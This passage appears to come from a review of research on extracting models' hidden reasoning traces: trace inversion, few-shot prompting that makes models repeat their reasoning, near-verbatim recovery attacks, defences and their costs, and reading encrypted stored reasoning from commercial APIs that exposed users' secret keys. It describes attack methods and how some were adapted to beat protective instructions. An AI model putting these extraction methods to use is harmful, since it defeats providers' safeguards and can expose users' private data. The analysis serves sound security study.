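On MATH500, however, the realistic attack improved only slightly on the untouched student. The gain was two points (ten problems out of 500) with GPT-5 mini as teacher and 0.6 points (three problems) with R1. Without summaries, the student scored 4.8 points lower than it had before training. The attack's gains on JEEBench were larger, at 3.3 points with GPT-5 mini and 8.0 with R1.

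The Llama student's results were mixed. With R1-Distill as the source and GPT-5 mini as the teacher, it scored 48.3% on MATH500, against 48.8% with R1-Distill's own traces, so the teacher added nothing there. On JEEBench the teacher raised its score from 11.3% to 16.8%, but the untouched Llama already scored 16.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, no version of the GPT-5 mini attack raised either student above its untouched score. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the mathematical style of the traces and what programming requires. The test may also have been unsuitable, since the paper reports that GPT-5 mini itself solved only 28.2% of the problems, slightly fewer than the untouched Qwen student.

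Zhang and colleagues think their results understate what is possible. They trained the inversion model on summaries about one fourteenth as long as the trace, whereas GPT-5 mini's are about a fifth as long. A better match might let the inversion model use more of the summary. Using more questions also helped, and with 15,000 the R1-trained version reached 80.8% on MATH500, though a fair test would need R1's own traces for an equally large set.

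### Results from other groups

Two later papers used trace inversion as a baseline for their own methods, and their results differ sharply. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) trained the same Qwen student with newer teachers. The student scored 70.9% on MATH-500 before training, and trace inversion raised this to 75.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as teacher and 77.4% with GLM-5.2. The gains of 4.5 and 6.5 points are similar to the 6.4 that Zhang and colleagues got from their strong source. The paper promotes a competing method, which scored higher still, so Yu, Wang and Wang had no reason to exaggerate the gains from trace inversion.

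Yu and colleagues included a control that the original paper lacks. They prompted each teacher for an ordinary step-by-step explanation in its visible answer and trained the student on that, which gave 75.3% and 76.1%. Trace inversion did better in all 16 combinations of teacher, student and test, by 0.1 to 5.2 points. So if the teacher provides such explanations, reconstruction may add only a little. Training on shorter explanations didn't harm their students either (72.1% and 73.4%), which suggests that the damage in the original paper depends on how terse the answers are.

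The other result is very poor. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples from coding-agent sessions, with answers from an OpenAI model. With traces from trace inversion, the student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+ and 6.6% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. With the same answers and traces from Wang's own method, it scored 59.2% and 60.1%. Wang found that the inverted traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and that the student trained on them got stuck repeating itself.

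This result deserves some caution because the paper advertises an API for the rival method and each figure comes from a single training run. The runs were also unstable, so the final checkpoint summarizes them poorly. The trace-inversion student scored 22.0% and 42.6% earlier in its training, and another student in the experiment dropped from 66.5% to 33.5% on HumanEval+ before recovering to 64.6%. Long coding sessions are also harder than the self-contained questions for which Zhang and colleagues designed the method. Neither *TraceForge* nor *Stepwise-Querying* names the source model in its description of the baseline, and in the original experiments that choice changed scores by several points. Still, the failure is consistent with the weak coding results in the original paper, so trace inversion has decent support in mathematics but very little in programming.

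Independent evidence gives some support to the complaint that the traces restate the answer, at least as a general danger. Lee, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared students trained on traces written with the correct answer in view and students trained on traces written without it. Traces written with the answer in view were far more likely to state it within their first fifth. On problems that both students finished, the student trained on these traces scored 9.5 points lower with Qwen3-8B and 21.1 points lower with the smaller Qwen3-4B. It also failed more often to reach any answer (with Qwen3-8B, on 7.4% of problems against 0.4%).

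An inversion model is always given the answer, so the danger applies to it. Its training offers some protection, because it learns to imitate traces from a source model that had to find the answer for itself. The platoon example suggests that this can work, since the prompted text states the 82 outright, while the trained model's text at least reads like a search for it. It is unclear how well the protection holds for unfamiliar material, such as a coding session, but recording where the answer first appears in the reconstructed traces would be an easy way to check.

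### Usefulness and similarity

Zhang and colleagues argue that, in practice, their traces do not need to match a closed model's real ones as long as the traces improve a student model, and they are right as far as copying is concerned.

In the experiments on R1, usefulness and overlap rise together. As token F1 goes from 49.0 to 52.8 to 57.1, the student's score on MATH500 goes from 66.4% to 71.8% to 77.6%. This doesn't show that a reconstruction that teaches well must be close to the original, because both numbers depend on how well the inversion model has learned to write like R1, which is a good teacher and, in these experiments, also the model that wrote the reference traces. For GPT-5 mini, the inversion model was still trained only on traces by R1 or R1-Distill, so it wrote in their style whatever GPT-5 mini's hidden reasoning looked like. The overlap with GPT-5 mini's real traces could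 be far below 58 without making the student any worse.

For GPT-5 mini, the similarity between reconstructed and hidden traces is therefore unknown. This matters to anyone who wants the trace for something other than training, such as finding out why the model gave a particular answer. The inversion model's only information about that was the question, the answer and the summary, which the user could already read.

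## Prompting a model to repeat its reasoning in its answer

An inversion model has to invent whatever the answer and the summary leave out, whereas the target model has just written the hidden trace and could in principle repeat it. In May 2026, Lu and colleagues published a way to make models do this, which they call Reasoning Exposure Prompting. It starts the user's request with a few example answers that contain reasoning, which lead the model to show its own.

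Prompting a model to repeat its reasoning in its answer gives the user a fairly good copy of the hidden reasoning, but the request itself changes that reasoning. On the paper's tests, a student model trained on the copies has a total score about a fifth higher than the same model without that training, and most of that gain comes from two very small exams.

### What the three comparisons test

The main experiments used 500 questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The main target was Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B, and the same model wrote the reasoning in the examples. Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that hides traces by instructing the model to keep its reasoning in the hidden part of the response and put only the answer outside it.

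Recording the conditioned trace as well as the native and elicited ones makes three comparisons possible:

- Elicited against conditioned tests whether the visible text is faithful to the hidden reasoning in the same response.
- Native against conditioned tests whether the request changed the hidden reasoning.
- Elicited against native tests how close the user gets to the trace that the provider normally hides.

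Lu and colleagues also tried a plain request to repeat the reasoning, without examples. The overlap scores below are ROUGE-L.

| Qwen3-14B | Plain request | Request with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited against conditioned | 0.141 | 0.618 |
| Native against conditioned | 0.397 | 0.337 |
| Elicited against native | 0.169 | 0.322 |
| Final answers that match the ordinary ones | 38.6% | 33.8% |
| Average length of the elicited trace (tokens) | 320 | 1,115 |

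With the plain request, the model wrote a short restatement that shared little wording with its hidden trace. With the examples, it wrote a restatement more than three times as long and much closer to the conditioned trace. The native and conditioned traces, which are separate attempts at the same question by the same model, score 0.337 against each other. The elicited and conditioned traces score nearly twice that, which is good evidence that the model was copying its hidden reasoning and not just solving the problem again.

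The elicited trace that the user sees is a fairly accurate copy of the conditioned trace, which is the reasoning the model wrote in response to an unusual request. The elicited trace is almost as close to the native trace (0.322) as the conditioned trace is (0.337), so nearly all of the distance from the native trace was there before the model began its visible text.

In one of the paper's examples, a box holds 5 black, 7 gold and 8 pink ties, and a question with five options asks for the probability of picking a pink one. Qwen3-14B's native, conditioned and elicited traces all reach 2/5. The native trace finds 8/20 and then compares the options as decimals. The conditioned trace also finds 8/20, but it converts the options to twentieths, notes that 12/20 would be the chance of a black or gold tie, and adds up the ties again near the end. The elicited trace follows the conditioned one almost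 word for word, including the remark about black and gold ties, but leaves out the second count.

### How much the request changes the reasoning

Native and conditioned traces would differ somewhat even without a special request, because a model rarely writes the same trace twice. The paper has no score for two native traces, so the best available comparison is the plain request, under which native and conditioned traces scored 0.397. The examples lowered this score by 0.06, but by only 0.008 in a later experiment on the same model. In that later experiment, Step F1, which compares reasoning steps instead of words, rose from 0.666 with the plain request to 0.967 with the examples. The examples may therefore change the wording and order of the reasoning more than the method.

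The final answers also suggest that something changed. The share that matched the model's ordinary answers fell from 38.6% to 33.8%, or by 24 questions out of 500. The drop could be partly chance, but the researchers tried 24 versions of the request with examples, and all had match rates between 29% and 35%. Badly formatted responses probably don't explain the drop, because one version had a match rate of 34.6% even though only 52% of its responses had the expected structure.

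One result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with a fair copy. In the test across repeated runs, elicited and conditioned traces from the same run scored only about 0.2, hardly more than traces from different runs. Most of the evidence still favours a fair copy, because the paper's other measurements for Qwen3-14B in the default setting are much higher and the example with the ties also looks like copying. However, only the repeated-run test checks whether a text belongs to its own run. Until somebody explains the difference, 0.618 is best taken as the result of one set-up.

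The elicited traces are also short. Lu and colleagues report that for Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, the elicited text was about half as long as the native trace. The examples appear to influence length. When they came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-14B's elicited traces averaged 617 tokens instead of 1,115 on the same target questions. A model that follows the examples' pattern may also match their length by dropping some of its own false starts and checks.

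### Differences between models

The researchers tried the same examples on five other open-weight models. The table orders the models by how closely their elicited traces matched the native ones.

| Model | Elicited against native | Elicited against conditioned | Native against conditioned | Answer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.355 | 0.618 | 0.421 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.322 | 0.618 | 0.337 | 33.8% |
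| Qwen3-32B | 0.292 | 0.640 | 0.328 | 24.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.222 | 0.255 | 0.370 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.158 | 0.621 | 0.208 | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.088 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 39.4% |

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. They point out that, within the Qwen3 family, the method worked best on the model that had also written the examples and worst on the largest model. They also suggest that Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are easier to exploit because of their built-in separation of reasoning from answers. The second explanation fits Gemma better than gpt-oss, whose elicited traces averaged only 203 tokens and had little in common with its conditioned ones.

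The paper calls Qwen3.6-27B "essentially immune" because its elicited traces scored only 0.158 against the native ones. The other two comparisons suggest that the model did show its hidden reasoning, but that the request had changed that reasoning a lot. Its elicited traces were as faithful to the conditioned traces as Qwen3-14B's were, but the conditioned traces were unlike the native ones. Its answers matched the ordinary ones more often than Qwen3-14B's did, so the changed reasoning was not obviously worse. These traces would be of little use for studying the model's normal reasoning, but they could still be useful for training a student model.

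The lowest score, 0.088 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, is also the least reliable. When the researchers measured the model again, with examples taken from the model itself, it scored 0.240 against the native trace. Its elicited traces were only 16% as long as the native ones, which limits the ROUGE-L score to about 0.27 even if every word matches in order. The words of a short text are easy to find scattered through a long one, so the higher score isn't evidence of copying. It does suggest that the native trace was protected mainly because the elicited ones were so short.

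Size alone does not seem to protect a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is over a hundred times as large as the model that wrote the examples, yet its elicited traces scored 0.869 against the conditioned ones, the highest figure in the paper. Against the native traces they scored 0.321, about the same as Qwen3-14B's traces did. The method produced no usable traces from three diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

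This variation is a practical weakness. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, note that methods of this type depend on how the target responds, whereas a trained reconstruction model needs only the question and the answer. Even where the method works well, it rarely produces an exact copy. In *EchoCoT*'s later test on three newer models and four sets of questions, the near-verbatim recovery rate never exceeded 5%.

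### What the student learned

To test how useful the elicited traces are, Lu and colleagues collected them for 10,000 questions and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same student model Zhang and colleagues used. For the main results, they kept only examples where the teacher's answer was correct. The table shows the results with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are editions of the American mathematics exam, and the JEE column covers the mathematics questions in JEEBench, with partial credit for incomplete answers. The last column is the sum of the five percentages.

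| What the student trained on | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | JEE mathematics | LiveCodeBench | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched student) | 71.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 35.9 | 15.8 | 133.8 |
| Answers | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 77.5 |
| Summaries of the traces | 69.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 16.8 | 129.3 |
| Reconstructed traces (trace inversion) | 71.4 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 9.2 | 131.3 |
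| Elicited traces | 72.8 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 41.1 | 15.8 | 161.9 |
| The teacher's real traces | 70.0 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 49.3 | 15.8 | 167.4 |

The paper's main reported result is that training on elicited traces scored 2.09 times as high as training on answers, 1.25 times as high as training on summaries and 1.23 times as high as training on reconstructed traces, and reached 96.7% of the result for real traces. All four figures follow from the sums in the last column. This comparison leaves out the student with no further training, which did better than the students trained on answers, summaries or reconstructed traces. The sum for elicited traces was 1.21 times that student's sum.

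The factor of 2.09 therefore mostly reflects the damage from training on bare answers, as the corresponding comparison did in the trace inversion experiments. Here, that training lowered the student's MATH500 score from 71.0% to 25.4%. The student's summed scores were 84 points higher after training on elicited traces than after training on answers. Avoiding the damage accounts for 56 of those points, and the other 28 are improvement over the original student.

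The figure of 96.7% is misleading in a similar way, because the student already reaches 80% of the summed score for real traces before training on any traces. Training on elicited traces adds 28.1 points, compared with 33.6 for real traces, which is 84% of the improvement. That is still a strong result if the underlying scores are reliable.

### How reliable the gains are

Three quarters of the improvement over the untouched student comes from the two AIME exams, which have only 30 problems each but count as much in the sum as the 500 problems of MATH500. Without them, the factor of 1.21 drops to 1.06. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, it drops from 1.21 to 1.09.

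Scores on so few problems vary a lot by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points on small exams like these, for nine models each tested with 20 random seeds. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model averaged between 42.9% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 in three evaluations, each with eight attempts per problem. The AIME scores in the student experiment are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests three attempts per problem.

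Still, some of the improvement on AIME 2025 is probably real. If the student made three attempts per problem, it went from 2 correct attempts out of 90 to 16. In all four versions of the experiment (two teachers, with and without the filter for correct answers), elicited traces raised the score to at least 13.3%. But the scores for real traces (15.6%), elicited traces (17.8%) and reconstructed traces (20.0%) are too close to rank.

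The choice of which version of each student to report also inflates the gains. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the student. Lu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the largest total gain on the same benchmarks they used for the final comparison. Some of that gain will be luck, and the untouched student cannot benefit in the same way because it has only one version. The bias is smaller when comparing two trained students, though it favours the one whose scores fluctuate more. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of problems would have avoided this.

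The JEE mathematics questions give the clearest evidence that the elicited traces lack something valuable. With no partial credit, the student scored 32.2% before training on traces. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, elicited traces raised this to 35.2% and real traces raised it to 48.5%, so the elicited traces provided less than a fifth of the gain from real ones. With Qwen3-32B they provided about 30% of it, with a score of 36.4% against 46.4% for real traces. The shortness of the elicited traces may explain this, although AIME problems also require long working and the gap there was small.

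On MATH500, by contrast, the real traces slightly lowered the student's score, while the elicited traces from Qwen3-14B raised it from 71.0% to 75.8%. Shorter traces may be easier for a small student to imitate on problems of moderate difficulty. Some of the advantage also comes from filtering out examples with wrong answers, since the score was 72.4% when the researchers kept them. The high overall percentage relative to real traces therefore averages a large shortfall on one test with small gains or losses on the others.

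The benefit outside mathematics looks small. On StrategyQA, a test of common-sense reasoning, students trained on Qwen3-14B's answers alone scored 71.6%, and those trained with elicited traces scored 72.9%. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the scores were 72.3% and 77.0%. On a test of symbolic logic, both kinds of student scored 100% with either teacher, so the test can't show a difference between them. Training on elicited traces from Qwen3-14B raised the student's LiveCodeBench score by about three points, but training on those from Qwen3-32B did not raise it.

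### A test on Gemini, and a missing control

Lu and colleagues rule out eliciting reasoning from commercial models in the main text of their paper, but they report one such experiment in the appendix. They applied the method to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained a larger student, Qwen2.5-32B, on the visible text. The student's total score on the five tests rose from 178.8 to 216.5, again a factor of 1.21. The gain depended less on AIME this time, and the JEE mathematics score without partial credit rose from 41.0% to 56.6%. Training the same student on summaries lowered its MATH500 score from 77.9% to 38.4%, and training it on bare answers lowered the score to 24.5%.

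This is better evidence of usefulness than the Qwen3 results, but not of recovery. Gemini's hidden trace was unavailable, so the researchers could not tell whether the visible text repeated it or was a new explanation for the user. They also could not train a student on the real traces to see how much the elicited ones had missed.

Neither experiment includes a student trained on the explanation a teacher gives when simply asked to show its working. Yu and colleagues ran that control with the same Qwen student, which scored about as high on MATH-500 as the best student trained on Qwen3's elicited traces. Yu and colleagues used stronger teachers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a copier might get much of the benefit by just asking for an explanation, and the experiments on Reasoning Exposure Prompting don't rule this out.

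## Near-verbatim recovery, tested on open-weight models

Lu and colleagues' method usually returned a shortened or reworded version of the hidden trace. The method in *EchoCoT*, a paper published in August 2026 by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, often recovers the trace almost word for word. Its best version did so for two thirds of the hidden traces from one model and just under a third from another. The method relies on the model still having its earlier reasoning in its context, the text available to the model as it writes.

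### The test and its target

The researchers tested three models whose traces they could record: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. They took the 360 test questions from OpenThoughts, 40 from each of nine sources covering mathematics, science, programming and riddles. They tuned the method to each model on 540 other questions from the same sources.

In the results below, 90 is the ordinary threshold for near-verbatim recovery, and 95 and 99 are the two stricter thresholds. For a 10,000-token trace, they allow the length to be off by up to 1,000, 500 and 100 tokens respectively, and up to the same number of the original's tokens to be missing from the exact matches.

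The target is the conditioned trace, because the native trace comes from a separate, ordinary run and is not in the model's context to copy. The final answer matched the ordinary run's answer in 84.2% to 93.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the method.

The match rates have no baseline showing how often two ordinary runs agree, and such runs would also disagree sometimes. When the CISPA researchers ran Lu and colleagues' method on the same three models and judged the answers their own way, the match rate was 88.3% to 93.0%. So the much lower rates in Lu and colleagues' paper are probably due more to its models or its way of matching answers than to the request for reasoning.

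### How much the method recovered

| Model | 90 level | 95 level | 99 level | Lu and colleagues' method, 90 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 61.9% | 46.1% | 0.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.9% | 39.4% | 31.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.8% | 27.5% | 22.8% | 1.9% |

Around 70% of the recoveries that pass at the 90 level also pass at the 99 level, so when a model copies its trace closely enough to pass at 90, it usually copies nearly all of it.

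The researchers also tried simply asking for the reasoning and having a second model reconstruct it, but neither produced any near-verbatim recoveries. This is unsurprising, since the second model never sees the hidden trace, and the request came in a new turn, when the earlier reasoning was normally no longer in the context. Lu and colleagues' method is the fairer comparison, because the model writes its visible text directly after its hidden trace and could copy it. The model did so nearly verbatim for at most 7 of the 360 questions.

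The results depend heavily on tuning. A version the researchers wrote by hand recovered 36.1% of DeepSeek's traces, 20.8% of GLM's and 1.7% of Qwen's. A low rate for one version of the method is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and even the tuned rates may not be the maximum.

The tuned method also worked on three collections of questions that had played no part in the tuning, with 100 questions from each.

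| Model | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 71% | 64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 19% | 12% | 37% |

The researchers made only one attempt per question. With 100 questions, the margin of error is up to about ten points either way, so most differences between neighbouring figures could be due to chance. Qwen's higher rate on programming questions is probably real, but the other two models' rates were lower on them, so programming traces are not easier to recover in general.

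### What a near-verbatim match establishes

In the paper's most striking example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a hidden trace of 21,106 tokens for a difficult physics question. The recovered text has 21,109 tokens, and only three of the trace's 1,132 lines differ. Those three have the same content, but their formulas are in LaTeX, a typesetting code, in the original and in ordinary mathematical symbols in the recovered text.

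A second attempt at the problem could not plausibly produce this match. Suppose that, at every step, a model solving the problem again had a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token as before. Its chance of repeating the whole trace would be

$$0.999^{21106}\approx 7\times 10^{-10},$$

or about one in 1.5 billion. The calculation is crude, because a text that departs from the original can return to it, as this one did three times. But 99.9% is also far too generous. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, two native traces by the same DeepSeek model for the same mathematics problem had almost no five-word sequences in common.

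Research on memorised training data also treats longer matches as stronger evidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) objects to counting five-word matches as evidence that a model has memorised a book, because they can easily be coincidences, and gives the field's usual minimum as about 37 words. There is also a precedent for the 90% threshold in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, where Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count a 50-token passage as near-verbatim if at most five single-token edits separate it from the original. They also tested Wikipedia text newer than the model's training data and found almost no matches.

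Two texts by the same model about the same question will share some phrases, and the plain request gives some idea of how many. After their hidden traces had left the context, the three models wrote explanations that reproduced, on average, only 9% to 15% of the original tokens in matching spans, far below the 90% threshold.

The strongest evidence comes from a control on 100 of the test questions. With the hidden trace in the context, the method recovered 66 traces from DeepSeek, 48 from GLM and 24 from Qwen. It recovered none when the trace was removed, so the matches must have come from the trace in the context.

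An average ROUGE score cannot support this conclusion, because very different sets of results can produce the same average. GLM's recovered texts average a ROUGE-L of 0.661, and about two fifths of its traces came back almost word for word. The traces that Lu and colleagues elicited from Qwen3-14B averaged 0.618 against the conditioned traces. That average could come from a similar mixture of near-perfect copies and failures, or from 500 loose restatements. The success rates in *EchoCoT* count individual traces, so they show how many a copier would obtain.

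These recoveries are the best evidence so far that users can obtain a model's literal hidden text, not just something like it. But they are copies of conditioned traces, and the paper does not compare the wording of those traces with that of native ones.

### Where recovery fails

Long traces are harder to recover. Across all four collections of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate was between 59% and 86% in each length range below 16,000 tokens, but 32% above that. The 21,106-token example is therefore not typical for its length. The subject matters less than length, as DeepSeek's rate was at least 55% for each of the nine sources in OpenThoughts.

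The researchers sorted all the failures at the 90 level into four groups.

| Type of failure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (206 failures) | GLM-5.2 (369) | Qwen3.5-Plus (481) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text too short | 45.6% | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| Text too long | 26.2% | 21.7% | 20.2% |
| The attempt never got started | 20.4% | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| About the right length, but reworded | 7.8% | 7.3% | 10.6% |

The most common failure is an incomplete copy. The researchers looked through the copies that were too short and found no refusals. In those cases the models attempted the request but did it badly, so a model that follows instructions better might reveal more.

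Some outputs counted as failures would still be useful to a copier. An output fails the length test if it contains the whole trace along with a lot of other material, or if it copies the trace accurately but stops after 85% of it. The success rates therefore understate how much hidden text the method exposed, although the published breakdown does not show by how much.

The failure counts imply that when a model's text was about as long as the hidden trace, it was a near-verbatim copy 97% of the time for DeepSeek, 92% for GLM and 78% for Qwen. A matching length was therefore a good sign of copying for this method on these models, which is useful to know when testing commercial ones.

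### What the countermeasures did

The researchers tested several defences on the same 100 questions as the control. In some cases they also retuned the method to see whether it could adapt.

| Countermeasure | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 48% | 24% | 46.0% |
| Earlier reasoning removed from the context | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Protective instruction | 15% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
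| Protective instruction, method adapted | 29% | 0% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning-token count withheld | 25% | 17% | 2% | 14.7% |
| Reasoning-token count withheld, method adapted | 49% | 37% | 5% | 30.3% |
| All token counts withheld | 23–29% | 13–16% | 0–1% | 12.0–15.0% |
| Reasoning-token count misreported by up to 30% | 27–31% | 12–19% | 0–1% | 13.0–17.0% |

The protective instruction, which tells the model not to reveal or reproduce its hidden reasoning, was the most effective of the defences that leave the reasoning in place. With this instruction in place, the adapted method recovered 29% of the traces from DeepSeek but none from GLM or Qwen, a mean of 9.7%. A provider would have to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

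Token counts indicate how close a text is to the length of the hidden trace, and the researchers used them to tune the method. Withholding only the reasoning count was much less effective once they adapted the method, because they could still estimate it well from the total in the usage report. Withholding all the counts made tuning impossible, so the researchers went back to their handwritten version, which had a mean success rate of only 19.5% on the 360 questions even with the counts available. Most of the drop from 46.0% to 12–15% therefore comes from losing the tuning, and a provider that withheld its counts only after somebody had tuned the method would probably gain less.

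The results for misreported counts are also optimistic, since they assume that the copier takes the false numbers at face value.

### What they would cost ordinary users

The paper measures how well the defences work but not their effect on ordinary tasks. Other sources provide evidence about the effect of removing earlier reasoning. Models keep this reasoning mainly when they work as agents, alternating between reasoning and actions such as searching the web or running code. The reasoning may contain a plan or an intermediate result that the model needs for its next action. DeepSeek's developer guide, *Thinking Mode*, requires developers to send the earlier reasoning back in such tasks, and the API returns an error if they don't.

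Discarding a model's earlier reasoning seems to hurt performance only modestly on short tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 scores 5% better on TAUBench, a test of agents that use tools, when it keeps its reasoning. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports gains of about 2% to 5% for reasoning models on another such test. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), keeping old reasoning made little difference to how often an agent broke the rules of its task, as long as it reasoned afresh at each turn. But when the researchers extended the task to sixteen turns, keeping the full reasoning lowered the violation rate by 2.8 percentage points.

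Losing earlier reasoning probably does more harm on longer and more complicated tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning brings particularly large gains in software engineering and multi-step searches. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol playing games whose rules it had to work out. With its earlier reasoning available, the model learned better over time and spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Without that reasoning, users would get worse results and pay for the model to repeat work.

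The CISPA researchers call removal impractical for this reason. Their objection is fair if the provider removes all the reasoning, but removing part of it may be enough. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 agent tasks. After each step, they deleted up to 80% of the blocks of text in its latest reasoning, choosing those most predictable to another model. The average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent needed 25.5% fewer input tokens. In a separate test, deleting all of the latest reasoning lowered the score, but deleting it after the agent had written the relevant code to a file did not.

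A model can't copy text that is no longer in its context, so this kind of pruning might protect much of a trace with little downside for users. But Wang and colleagues were trying to save tokens and did not test it against extraction. The remaining blocks might also be the most valuable to a copier, since they are the hardest to predict.

The protective instruction adds almost nothing to running costs, but its likely drawback is that the model becomes too cautious. It might refuse to explain its working to a student, for example, or to save notes that an agent needs later. The instruction also includes a warning not to trust tool outputs, which could make the model ignore legitimate results. A provider could measure these effects by running its usual tests with and without the instruction.

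Withholding token counts would make bills harder to check. *CoIn* (2025) found that the hidden reasoning customers pay for often uses more than ten times as many tokens as the answer, and customers already have to trust the provider's count. *Token Inflation* (2026) warns that even slightly exaggerated counts would cause substantial overcharging at scale. Without counts, a developer could not tell which requests were expensive or notice a sudden increase in hidden reasoning.

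Misreported counts would cause less trouble for a large customer, because errors in both directions would mostly cancel out. Over 10,000 requests of similar length, random errors of 20% to 30% would typically shift the total by about a quarter of a percent. The count for any single request would still be wrong, and a provider that charged by the true count would send bills that don't match its own usage reports.

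## Recovered traces of closed commercial models

Two papers from August 2026 report recovering traces from closed commercial models, where the evidence has to be indirect. One gives strong evidence that its researchers read genuine hidden reasoning from all three companies' models, through a flaw the companies have since fixed. The other, *EchoCoT*, gives decent evidence that the traces it recovered from two Claude models are genuine, and weaker evidence for three Gemini models.

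### Checking a copy without the original

We can check a recovered trace only against the reported token count and, for some requests, the provider's summary. A closer length match is stronger evidence that the trace is a copy. Suppose the hidden trace has 5,000 tokens, and a text that isn't a copy is equally likely to have any length from 2,500 to 7,500. Such a text would come within 10% of the right length one time in five, so a single match that close is weak evidence. It would come within 5% one time in ten and match exactly about one time in 5,000, so an exact match is strong evidence. Several looser matches together can also be strong evidence, since five independent texts would all come within 5% only one time in 100,000.

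This argument fails if somebody picked the text because of its length. It also isn't direct evidence about the wording. Support for a summary's claims isn't either, because the paraphrase in the 12 times 15 example supported all of them.

### Stored reasoning from 17 models

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that the encrypted reasoning that providers return to customers could be read back as plain text. They tested six Claude models, six OpenAI models and five Gemini models, including the then-recent Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They recovered native traces, since each model had written its reasoning in response to an ordinary question. Lu and colleagues' method and *EchoCoT* recover only conditioned traces.

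Each model solved 120 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. On the project's page, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median recovered trace had the same length as the original for all three providers, and that 82% to 89% of traces were within 5% of the original length. They counted the recovered text's tokens with the original model's API, so differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison. The test covers traces of up to 12,000 tokens.

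Some of this agreement would occur without any copying, because hard problems lead most models to write more. In another of the paper's experiments, the trace lengths of Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, a model from a different developer, had a rank correlation of 0.77. But that correlation only shows that both models wrote more on the same problems, which doesn't explain why the lengths should agree to within 5%.

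The match rates are much better evidence for Claude than for OpenAI's models or Gemini, because the researchers did not select Claude's texts by length. For OpenAI's models, they produced up to 50 candidates per trace and kept the one closest to the billed length. If each candidate had a 10% chance of coming within 5% of that length, as in the example above, at least one of 50 independent candidates would do so 99.5% of the time. For Gemini, they took the three closest of up to 20 candidates and had a model merge them. The length matches are therefore weak evidence on their own for OpenAI's models and hard to interpret for Gemini.

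The contents of the recovered text are more convincing evidence that it is real. Panfilov and colleagues also recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning from 6,708 agent sessions that other people had published online. In the sessions of real users, they found 704 private items, such as passwords, names and the secret keys that give programs access to a service. All but 64 also appeared in the visible part of the session, which the researchers had not used in the recovery. A model making up plausible reasoning might guess a common name, but it could not guess somebody's secret key.

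This is strong evidence that the method read real stored reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that every word is right. A language model wrote out the recovered text and could have omitted or changed parts of it, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify every token. The method may also have worked less well on mathematics. They compared AIME 2025 traces with the providers' summaries, keeping only traces within 5% of the billed length, which left 18 from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If they tried all 30 problems, 60% of the Opus traces and 50% of the GPT traces met that limit.

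That comparison also shows why a summary is an unreliable check. One summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and contained no mathematics, so a very poor copy could pass against it. Another presented a tentatively recalled value as definite, which means a perfect copy could lose points. This argument is somewhat circular, because the researchers had to trust the recovered trace to find fault with the summary.

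### No training test, and a fix

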